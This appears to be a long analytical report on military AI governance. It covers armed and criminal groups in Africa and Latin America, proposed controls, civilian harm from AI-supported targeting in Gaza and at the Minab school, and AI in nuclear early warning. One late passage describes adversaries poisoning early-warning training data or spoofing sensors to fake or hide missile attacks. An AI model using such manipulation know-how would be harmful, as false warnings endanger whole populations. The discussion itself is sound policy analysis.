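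The fighting in the Sahel has spread since then. According to Nsaibia (2026), JNIM began an offensive across the central Sahel and into Benin in early February 2026, and Islamic State Sahel Province has claimed attacks in new parts of south-western Niger. ACLED found that deaths in Benin had already risen by nearly 70% in the first eleven months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Coastal West African states that used to be some distance from the war might now reasonably judge that within a few years they will face a group that already knows how to fight with drones.

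The groups also do damage that attack counts don't include. ACLED describes a fuel and transport blockade that hit Mali's capital, Bamako, hard, and the kidnapping of 30 foreigners in Mali and Niger in eleven months. Better surveillance could help a group enforce a blockade, even if it never builds an autonomous weapon. Islamic State West Africa Province already uses drones for surveillance or intelligence gathering, which accounted for all of its drone incidents that were not attacks.

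Experts and civil society representatives at the Nairobi round table wanted governments to prioritize keeping AI from armed groups and insurgents. They were particularly concerned about indirect harm to local communities, and some proposed that rule-making start from the harms people suffer. Afina mentions language barriers, ethnic tensions and competition for resources as features of African conflicts. In such places, a fake recording of one community's leader threatening another community could cause violence without any new weapon, although Afina reports no such case.

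Meanwhile, African forces are using AI against these groups. Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark III* reports that Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme, speaking at a 2025 UNIDIR conference, described uses that included tracking communications, predicting incidents and analysing encrypted social media activity. Some cities reportedly use facial recognition and prediction software against violent crime. Use of these systems is growing much faster than the institutions that should supervise them. The same conflicts therefore make African governments fear that insurgents will get AI and give them a strong reason to buy it themselves.

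### Crime without wars between states

Latin American and Caribbean governments seldom expect to fight one another. Afina found in 2024 that countering organised and transnational crime was the main priority of most, if not all, of them. Many in the region considered AI for policing and border security more important than AI for the armed forces, so the organisers widened the region's consultations.

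Afina and Mannsperger report a similar concern at the UNIDIR conference, which was not part of the consultations, so that wider agenda is not the only source of the concern. Francisco Rodríguez, of the Latin American research institute FLACSO in Ecuador, spoke there of powerful trafficking networks, criminal organisations and armed groups in a region without major wars between states. The most relevant uses of AI seemed to be border management, predictive policing software and drones that monitor ecosystems.

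A cartel and an insurgent group may want different things from AI. An insurgent group usually wants to defeat or replace the government in some area, so weapons and propaganda matter greatly to it. A cartel mainly wants to make money and may prefer to avoid attention. AI that helps it commit fraud, launder money or anticipate police raids could be more useful to it than an autonomous weapon. Listing "armed and criminal groups" as one risk hides this difference, and controls on drones would address only part of the criminal problem.

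Small states are also concerned about how larger countries use AI when helping them fight crime. Some Caribbean governments have agreed to such help, and participants in 2024 said that these operations often used AI in ways the host government could not see. A small state that needs the help may then have no way to find out why a foreign system singled out one of its citizens. Participants thought that transparency standards for cross-border operations would help.

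### What individual governments have written

Most of the letters to the Secretary-General from these two regions emphasise something other than armed and criminal groups, which suggests that such groups may not be every government's first concern.

Egypt, the only African state to reply in time, called lethal autonomous weapons the most pressing threat from military AI. Its next priorities for the talks were other systems that enable the use of force or make it more likely, along with command and target selection. It listed misuse and proliferation by non-state actors among the risks, but asked for discussions to focus mainly on the military domain and leave aside wider security. This is nearly the opposite of the Latin American decision to include policing.

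Kenya did not send a letter by the deadline, but its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, has spoken publicly about military AI that promotes "peace, security, and human dignity". ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, describes Kenya as a leading advocate of rigorous risk assessment and human oversight. Kenya may strongly fear armed groups, but these statements do not show that it does.

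Chile came closer to the regional focus on armed and criminal groups. It asked for controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from obtaining harmful military AI and warned that AI could help terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Argentina also listed the spread of autonomous systems to non-state actors as a risk, along with the possibility that technological gaps between states would become permanent.

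El Salvador declared a state of emergency against gangs in 2022, but its letter does not mention gangs or armed groups. It deals mainly with civilians, biased data and human control, though it notes that people could use 3D printers to make small arms. Mexico, where cartels are a major security problem, devoted much of its letter to autonomous weapons and called for a ban on those that cannot distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

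Part of the explanation is surely the narrower wording of the United Nations request. The Santiago meeting covered policing and organised crime as well, and El Salvador and Mexico were both there. Chile's letter lists twelve countries from the region that took part:

- Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay
- Costa Rica, El Salvador and Mexico
- the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago

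Peru wrote that it had attended the related regional workshop as well, although Chile does not list it.

There is good evidence that armed and criminal groups are a major concern at regional meetings, but much weaker evidence that individual governments put them first when they write to the UN. From the letters alone, a reader would probably conclude that Latin America's main concern is human control over force.

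### One problem and three legal responses

States in Africa, in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in the group of regions that met in Istanbul in 2024 have repeatedly raised the problem of armed groups. Afina compares how they approach it in law. To illustrate the differences, suppose an armed group attacks a market with an AI-guided drone, and the government responds with AI surveillance of the district the attackers came from.

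African states would tend to start with the rights of the people affected, particularly under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. These include the right to life and protection against discrimination, which matters if the surveillance singles out one ethnic group. Article 23(1) also gives peoples a right to national and international peace and security, which Afina connects with the continent's post-colonial experience. Because peace and security is a right of peoples as well as a goal of governments, both the attack and a destabilising response could raise questions under the Charter. African states also emphasise consequences for trade and for economic and social rights, so if the surveillance kept traders away from the market for a year, that would count as part of the harm.

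States at the Istanbul meeting, which covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, would ask who can be held responsible for the attack. International humanitarian law binds armed groups as well as states once there is an armed conflict, but enforcing it takes political will, money and access to the site of the attack. AI adds a technical difficulty, because if a fault made the drone hit the market, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong. The developer may also be a foreign company that says it never sold to the group. States at the meeting wanted more research on how to establish responsibility, including in "grey zone" operations that are neither clearly peace nor clearly war. They were also interested in ways to compensate civilian victims.

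Latin American and Caribbean states would be more likely to treat the attack as a crime and the response as police work. Many confrontations with gangs are not armed conflicts in the legal sense, so humanitarian law may not apply, but human rights law does. Many human rights treaties, including the American Convention on Human Rights, prohibit arbitrary killing. Afina describes this as killing that complies with neither international standards on the right to life nor domestic law. The police could not justify a killing just by saying that a computer had identified the person as a gang member.

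All three groups of states accept that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict and that human rights law matters outside it, and Afina does not present their approaches as rival views of the law. They differ in what they want done. The Istanbul group's main concern leads it to demand compensation and better investigations. Latin American states want limits on how security forces use AI. African states generally want a regional instrument that takes local conditions into account, and national strategies to implement it.

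Although both regions strongly fear armed groups, they rely heavily on human rights law, which places its duties mainly on states. That law also requires governments to protect people from violence by others, so a state that lets gangs take over a town can be failing in its duties. Many people in both regions have reason to fear the security forces as well as the groups they fight, and a legal approach that dealt only with the insurgents would leave out the surveillance in the example.

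Limits on the state can prevent abuses by the police, but they will not stop cartels from getting drones or AI models. That requires measures that affect sellers, developers and smugglers.

### Could controls keep AI from these groups?

Governments have proposed controls on the spread of military AI, but others have supplied most of the details. Experts at the 2025 round tables suggested end-user agreements, traceability and licensing. In an end-user agreement, the buyer promises the seller to use the equipment itself and not to pass it on without permission. A traceable system carries a record, or "digital footprint", so that investigators who recover it can find out who last owned it lawfully. In a licensing scheme, an authority sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, including how likely they are to spread or be misused, and can apply stricter rules to the riskier ones.

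These measures suit some routes much better than others:

| Route | Measure that could help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones | End-user agreements for risky models; traceability | Ordinary models that buyers resell for cash |
| Freely available models | Licensing before release | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Criminal services | Police work; closing accounts | Services that run on private copies of models |
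| State stocks | Traceability; better security at bases | Equipment that loses its record after capture |

Traceability is mostly useful after a leak, but it can also prevent some leaks, because an officer who sells drones from a military store takes a greater risk if investigators can trace each one back to that store. End-user agreements work best when there are few sellers and each sale is large, as with military drones, and would be almost useless for a product that shops sell by the thousand.

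Licensing raises a harder question because the experts disagreed about whether "dual-use" is a property of the system or depends on what someone does with it. An authority can assess a property of the system before the sale, but if dual-use depends on use, the authority has to guess what the buyer will do, since the same image-recognition program may find wildfires for one customer and people for another. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares names AI's dual-use nature as one of three particularly pressing issues for governments.

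The strongest objections to controls on AI come from states that buy their technology. Egypt wants to reduce proliferation to armed groups but opposes "discriminatory export controls" and arbitrary international oversight, and it insists on states' right to acquire AI and dual-use technology. Chile wants controls to preserve equal access to AI for non-military uses. According to Afina, measures against misuse should not unfairly disadvantage states with fewer resources, which benefit most from cheap or free systems. This concern has some historical basis, since exporters that decide which customers are safe can exclude poorer states and give them little say in the decision.

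Whether a control saves lives overall depends on how much it limits armed groups and how much it limits the state. In another invented example, AI would enable armed groups to kill 100 more people a year in some country, and would enable its army and police to save 150 more. A control that halves the groups' gain prevents 50 deaths, but if it also cuts the state's gain by a third, the army and police save 50 fewer people and the country is no better off. If the groups get around the control easily and lose only a tenth of their gain, it prevents 10 deaths and the state still saves 50 fewer people. But if the control halves the groups' gain and exemptions for lawful users limit the state's loss to a tenth of its gain, it prevents 50 deaths and the state saves 15 fewer people.

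The value of a control therefore depends on whom it affects most. Controls on free models seem quite likely to restrict legitimate users more than criminals, since a cartel can ignore a licence that a health ministry or a police force would obey. Controls on specialised military equipment look more promising because governments buy most of it openly, insurgents cannot easily make it, and manufacturers can usually identify their customers. Peru argued in its letter that safeguards against military misuse need not hinder AI research in other fields, which is more plausible for a rule about loitering munitions than for one about language models.

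A lot would depend on companies. Round-table participants said that large technology firms often have some policy on responsible use, while specialised defence companies may not. Firms usually agree contracts for dual-use products in peacetime, before anyone knows how the buyer will use them. One suggestion was to add clauses against sales to a customer's adversaries, though participants thought these would need to be assessed case by case. At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched a framework for responsible behaviour by companies in this field. Buyers can refer to it when they negotiate, but it is voluntary, so a firm that sells carelessly can decline to adopt it.

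### Would prohibitions help the groups?

Afina reports that some Latin American states agree that regulation is much needed but fear that prohibitions could stop them from fighting armed groups that may already use AI. Argentina made a related point in its letter, asking states to avoid premature rules that limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technology.

One answer is that states already accept rules that their opponents break. An army has no right to attack civilians, even if insurgents do. Governments follow such rules partly because they consider the conduct wrong and partly because abuses can drive people towards the insurgents. This answer is good if the banned system would mostly be used unlawfully anyway, but weaker if a government could lawfully use the system to protect its people.

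Egypt proposes banning weapons that work without human control and regulating the rest. El Salvador would regulate or prohibit certain functions, particularly those that limit human control over force, and would accept starting with standards of responsible behaviour before moving to binding law. Neither proposal would stop the police from using AI to trace money, search shipping records or protect their networks. Austria notes that AI can help detect illicit payments for weapons programmes, and similar methods might work against a cartel's suppliers.

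The conflict is sharper where defence has to be very fast. Some states argued in 2024 that it may be neither feasible nor desirable for a person to approve each action of an AI system that defends against cyberattacks. A government could make the same argument about a system that shoots down a swarm of drones over a barracks. A treaty that required human approval for every interception could slow the defenders but not the attackers, who had not signed it. Drafters could allow automatic defences against incoming drones and missiles while requiring human control over attacks on people. They would still have to decide what to permit when the only way to stop the drones is to attack the person flying them.

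## Which states put harm to civilians first?

In the 2024 consultations, some Asian states put harm to civilians first. No region did so as a whole, although Latin American and Caribbean states came close with their emphasis on human rights. Afina calls this concern the "humanitarian impact" of military AI and does not define it. It broadly covers:

- attacks that kill civilians by mistake, or kill more of them than the military gain can justify
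- systems that wrongly identify certain kinds of people as threats
- deaths for which nobody has to answer
- a greater readiness to use force, because AI makes it cheaper or safer for the attacker

Afina discusses more frequent use of force under escalation, but it would usually also mean more civilian deaths. International humanitarian law already covers many of these risks. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, must do what is feasible to verify a target, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

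### Who raises this concern

The Asian states that stressed harm to civilians saw this as compatible with concern about misuse or strategic stability. Some states in the region wanted to prohibit uses of AI with highly destructive effects, while allowing those meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. Others preferred to judge case by case, to avoid losing useful technology to a blanket ban. A ban based on intended use would be hard to enforce, since the same software can pick a target for a radio jammer or a large bomb.

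Latin American and Caribbean states tend to focus on the purpose of humanitarian law, which is to limit the effects of war and protect civilians. Many think AI dehumanises war further. According to Afina, states elsewhere are more likely to ask what the law permits and how to comply with it. This is a difference of emphasis, because the law itself requires attackers to minimise civilian deaths.

The region also has a broader idea of harm, which includes damage to political, economic, social and cultural rights, and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. Surveillance that frightens people away from a protest or a clinic would count, even without physical violence. Foreign forces that help Caribbean states fight crime can also cause such harm when their use of AI is opaque, for example through a wrongful arrest for which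 nobody is held accountable.

Of the letters to the Secretary-General, El Salvador's fits this concern best because it addresses civilians and biased data. Mexico's call to ban weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilian ones also fits. Egypt names lethal autonomous weapons as the most pressing threat, but its motive is harder to interpret, since a state can also oppose such weapons because it fears falling behind its rivals. Afina reports that most government representatives from West Asia and the Middle East supported a "human-centric approach" in 2025. Their motives are also hard to interpret, because human control can protect a government's authority over its own forces as well as civilians.

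The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot adequately predict, and restrict all other autonomous weapons. Its position on decision-support software is less strict. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), the ICRC accepted that faster and wider analysis could help commanders spare civilians, but warned that relying too heavily on the results could lead to worse decisions.

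### Is greater lethality an opportunity?

At the 2025 consultations, this concern led to a dispute about wording. Governments listed support for combat, including AI in weapons, among the opportunities of "responsible" military AI. Several states, particularly from Latin America and the Caribbean, welcomed AI for logistics, humanitarian aid, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians, but objected to treating greater lethality as an opportunity. They argued that this contradicted both responsibility and the aim of promoting peace and security.

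A country resisting an invasion has a legitimate reason to want weapons that kill enemy soldiers more efficiently. That reason carries less weight in a region without wars between states, where the people most likely to die from a more lethal weapon may be the country's own citizens. A weapon that needs one shot instead of five is also more lethal and may kill fewer bystanders, but this is a weaker argument for listing lethality as an opportunity, because governments could list accuracy instead and the objecting states would probably agree.

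### From data to strike

Suppose an army wants to find the buildings its enemy uses in a city. It collects satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and keeps a record of each building in a database. Software compares these records and recommends targets. An analyst checks each recommendation, other staff choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill, and a commander decides whether to strike.

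The data can be wrong before the software runs. If a barracks has become a clinic and nobody has updated the record, the software may still recommend it as a target. A recommendation that combines old and new data can also look more current than it is. A source told The Intercept (2026) that staff should corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine both the target and the civilians nearby in as close to real time as possible.

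The software will also make its own mistakes. In an invented example, the city has 10,000 civilian buildings and 100 that the enemy uses. The software correctly flags 90% of the enemy's buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. Of the 190 targets it recommends, 90 are right and 100 are wrong, because civilian buildings far outnumber the enemy's. The table shows how different human checks would change these numbers, if reviewers never reject a real target.

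| Human check | Real targets | Wrong targets left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Careful, catches 80% of errors | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Careful, but 20 errors come from old records that reviewers also use | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| Hurried, catches 20% of errors | 90 | 80 | 47% |

In the third case, the reviewers approve all 20 errors that come from old records, because they look the buildings up in the same database. A second opinion is much less useful if it relies on the same information as the first.

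Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can lead even a careful reviewer to check recommendations too hastily. An analyst who has just seen the software get 50 cases right will not expect the next one to be wrong, and rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. In 2024, states saw a particular risk where armed forces depend on such software without adequate training or clear rules of engagement.

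Time pressure makes this worse. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day requires 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts. An army with 50 analysts can either cut each check to 24 minutes or strike fewer targets.

Even when the target is right, the strike may kill too many civilians. If staff judge a building empty because they detect no phones inside, they will miss a family that has switched its phones off to save power.

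After a wrongful strike, the analyst can blame the software, the supplier can blame the army's data, and the commander can blame both. States generally agree that the commander remains responsible. But if nobody can reconstruct why the system recommended a building as a target, investigators may not know whether the fault was in the data, the design or the human review.

### Why buyers worry about foreign data

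Most states in the 2025 consultations expected to buy military AI abroad rather than develop their own. A supplier measures a system's error rate on its own data, and the rate may be much higher in the buyer's country. For example, software that sorts intercepted calls may handle the capital's dialect well but a border region's badly.

Facial recognition provides some of the best measurements of this problem. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Many wrongly matched photos of two different people far more often for East Asian, West African and East African faces than for Eastern European ones, in some comparisons about 100 times as often. Several algorithms from China, however, had low error rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter a great deal.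 Algorithms have improved since then, but differences in error rates still matter to buyers. At a checkpoint that 10,000 people pass each day, a false-match rate of 0.1% would flag ten innocent people a day, while a rate of 1% would flag 100.

In the 2025 procurement exercise, many participants wanted the training data for the surveillance swarm because they feared the data would not reflect local conditions. Some had the same worry about the decision-support system. In 2024, Asian states had insisted on clear and robust acceptance tests for systems they buy off the shelf, partly because conditions at sea in the region are unusual.

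Better local data would help, but some governments have few digital records, and others may not want to give a foreign company detailed information about their citizens. The data can also reflect local prejudice. If the police have stopped one ethnic group more often than others, a system trained on their records may flag that group more often too.

### Gaza

Some of the most serious allegations about AI-supported targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an article in +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the system of the same name. They said Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

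The officers said the army had checked a sample and found that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked were not militants. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though a mark did not always lead to an attack. Some errors reportedly arose because police or civil defence workers communicated in similar ways to militants, or because a resident shared a militant's name.

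The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the system's logs and the analysts' records.

The officers also said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. People made that decision, and identifying every militant correctly would not have saved those civilians. The death toll in Gaza alone is therefore not enough to determine how much harm AI caused, because a permissive policy and an unreliable system could each produce a high number.

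### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

There is good evidence that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike on the Minab school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base, and officers at US Central Command had used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates. Officials ignored warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to three sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence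 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The evidence that AI contributed is much weaker. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Tech Brew, Maven helped pick and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts cited by NDTV warned that tools like it leave very little time to verify their output. But these accounts describe the whole campaign and do not show what Maven did in this strike.

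Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) summarises some press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

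The official findings might resolve this, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that investigators sent them to Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review. One US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July.

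If the failures go back years, the first day's rush did not create the bad record, though it may help explain why nobody corrected it. Staffing may also have contributed, as NPR (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had drastically cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. For now, Minab is strong evidence of the danger of stale data and poor checking, but only weak evidence of the danger of AI.

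Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The organization also opposes basing targeting decisions solely on AI-generated recommendations. Banning such decisions might not have saved the school, since officers reportedly created the coordinates themselves.

Minab also shows that accountability can fail even without opaque software. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told RTÉ that the big question about military AI is who answers for its mistakes. At Minab, official secrecy has so far been the main obstacle to answering that question.

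### The case that AI can protect civilians

Afina found in 2024 that states generally thought AI could reduce some of the humanitarian harm of war. In 2025, participants suggested that image recognition could help forces distinguish civilians from fighters, and that quickly analysing large amounts of data could help them weigh civilian harm against military advantage. AI might also help peacekeepers notice early signs of violence.

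The United States made a fuller case in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It argued that such technologies could make commanders more aware of civilians, improve estimates of a weapon's effects and make strikes more accurate. Munitions could also destroy or deactivate themselves, so that fewer remained to kill people after a battle. Finally, machines could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. An uncrewed vehicle can wait to see whether a movement in a window is a child, because no soldier dies if the vehicle is lost.

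This argument compares AI with people working without it. Soldiers and analysts get tired and angry, overlook things and forget to update files. A program that compared recent satellite images with an old target list might have detected that part of a base had become a school. In Minab, software reportedly flagged intelligence as old, but people ignored the warning. If AI tools make fewer fatal mistakes than unaided staff, a government that refuses to use them will kill more civilians than it would have with them.

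Participants in 2025 added the condition that the systems must reliably help forces comply with the law, as well as being technically reliable. A drone that always hits the coordinates it receives is technically reliable, but it will hit a school if it is given the school's coordinates.

### What evidence would decide the matter?

Much of the disagreement is about what armies will do with the time and accuracy that AI gives them. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill two civilians each, and AI then halves the deaths per strike. Total deaths fall from 2,000 to 1,000 if the number of strikes stays the same, but rise to 3,000 if AI finds so many targets that the army carries out 3,000 strikes. Supporters of military AI could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, so the total for the whole war matters more than the total for a month.

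Besides evidence about accuracy, researchers would need the number of strikes and the civilian deaths from each, for similar targets with and without AI. They would also need to know how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected. Independent counts such as those of Airwars could help check an army's own figures. The comparison would still be difficult, because an army might use AI mostly for its hardest cases, which would make the technology look worse than it is.

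Armed forces could more easily test how well people check the AI's recommendations. In an exercise, organisers could hide known errors among the recommended targets, such as a former barracks that is now a school, and measure how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. They could give other teams the same cases without AI. If the teams with AI caught more errors even at wartime speed, this would be good evidence for the optimists.

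The records from Minab could also show whether Maven recommended the school, whether anyone looked at a recent image and who dismissed the warnings. If officers took the coordinates from an old list and AI played no part, the case for fearing AI in particular would be weaker. If Maven ranked the school as a priority and reviewers approved it within seconds, the states that worry most about civilians would have a documented example of automation bias.

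## How could AI make the use of nuclear weapons more likely?

Without launching a missile itself, AI could make nuclear war more likely by misleading the people who decide, rushing them, or making them fear losing their own weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could already be raising the risk that people will start a nuclear war. The nearest precedent for an automatic launch is probably Perimeter, a 1980s Soviet system meant to send an order to retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. It reportedly still left the last step to a small crew in a bunker.

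### Where AI is used in nuclear command

The American nuclear command and control system alone has about 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They do several different jobs, and the public evidence of AI use varies a lot between them.

| Function | What it involves | Public evidence of AI in the United States |
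|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detecting launches and judging whether they are an attack | In development |
| Intelligence | Following rivals' forces and intentions | In use |
| Planning | Choosing targets and preparing options | Proposed; no public evidence of use in nuclear war plans |
| Advice to leaders | Presenting the situation and the options | Planned as decision support; nothing public on AI that recommends nuclear use |
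| Transmission of orders | Getting authentic orders to the forces | Some work on cybersecurity; other uses under discussion |
| Force management | Keeping weapons and crews ready | Planned for missile maintenance |

Early warning has relied on computers since the 1950s. By the 1970s, US satellites were automatically recognising the infrared glare of missile exhaust, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.

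One use of AI in nuclear forces is intelligence. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast data streams, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers have also suggested using AI to get orders through quickly and securely. Maintenance is probably the least worrying use. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman III missile data, which is now scattered over 60 systems.

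Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. But AI could enter them indirectly, because most American nuclear command systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions. For example, Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was looking for AI to interpret missile threats in September 2026. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) adds that the software must deliver alerts, each with a confidence rating, within five seconds of receiving new data. Although this is a missile-defence project, its conclusions might well reach a president facing a possible nuclear attack.

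Experts disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command and control. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories and agencies. This is weak evidence, since the projects they describe involve research and testing what the models know. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses of AI at the Pentagon, such as planning and intelligence analysis.

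Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has little Cold War equipment to replace, so it can add new technology quickly. India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised systems, in which one failure could do more damage. These are reasons AI might matter in those countries, but they don't show that the countries use it.

### False and manipulated warnings

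Satellites and radars constantly pick up things that look a little like missiles, such as space debris and reflected sunlight. Software filters these signals and shows an operator the suspicious ones. If the operator reports a possible attack, senior officers confer and then brief the leader, who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire before the missiles would land. If the warning is false, firing would start a nuclear war.

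False alarms of missile attacks happened before modern AI. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show missiles that did not exist. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

Petrov was right to consider how plausible an attack was, because even a very accurate system will mostly give false alarms if attacks are extremely rare. Suppose that on any given day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

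P(attack given alarm) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the prior chance of an attack on a given day (0.00001), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.001). The top of the fraction is 0.0000099 and the bottom is 0.0000099 + 0.00099999, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.0098, or 1%. Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,100 alarms would be real.

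A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table is based on a second sensor as accurate as the first.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% |
| Two independent sensors give an alarm | 91% |
| Two sensors give an alarm, but the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| The first sensor gives an alarm and the second does not | 0.01% |
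| One sensor gives an alarm in a crisis, when the prior chance is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The third row shows how AI could make warnings less reliable even if it improved each sensor. If the same program interprets the satellite and the radar data, one flaw can produce both alarms. Two separate programs could also share a flaw if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. The officers would see two confirmations and might believe the chance of a real attack was 91% when it was 9%.

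The last row shows why a false alarm is most dangerous when relations are already bad. Leaders then have good reason to take the alarm seriously, even though the sensor's accuracy hasn't changed. Agahi warns that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

These calculations assume that errors happen by chance. An adversary could cause them deliberately by feeding the sensors false signals or by planting misleading examples in the program's training data (data poisoning). A state planning a surprise attack would usually rather hide its missiles than fake an attack, so manipulation might cause more missed attacks than false alarms. However, a third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a motive to fake an attack, and could do it during a crisis. Leaders could then learn very little from a false-alarm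 rate measured in peacetime.

### Too much trust in advice

Even when the sensors work properly, leaders can make bad decisions if software presents the results badly. Suppose a satellite detects a possible launch that radar has not confirmed. A decision-support program combines this with intelligence about the rival's troop movements in a short summary that leaves out how uncertain the satellite report was. It also lists several possible responses. The officers have only four minutes, too little time to check the original data, so they brief the leader from the summary, and the leader approves the first response listed.

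Pledges to keep humans in control would not prevent this, because a human would still be giving the order. John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI used across the command system could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

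Hays compares the danger to a 1988 incident in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had only minutes to decide and mistook the aircraft for an attacking fighter. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, so the error was not simply too much trust in a computer. People under stress can ignore good information as well as accept bad information, so better software will help only if they can take in what it shows them.

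Some delays in nuclear command are deliberate. Hays gives the example of the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The locks slow the process and leave time for a last human check. An engineer who used AI to remove every delay could also remove the time for that check.

### Hidden missiles that AI might find

Nuclear-armed states hide some of their weapons, usually on submarines or on trucks that move around. A rival then knows that a first strike would not destroy all the weapons and that the state would retaliate with the rest. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, is one of the main supports of strategic stability. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) lists weaker confidence in second-strike capability among the dangers of nuclear AI.

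AI could weaken that confidence by combining satellite images, sonar recordings, intercepted signals and other data to find the hidden weapons. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the four searches are independent, the chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one submarine survives and could destroy the rival's cities. If AI raised the chance of finding each submarine to 99%, the chance that any survived would fall to about 4%.

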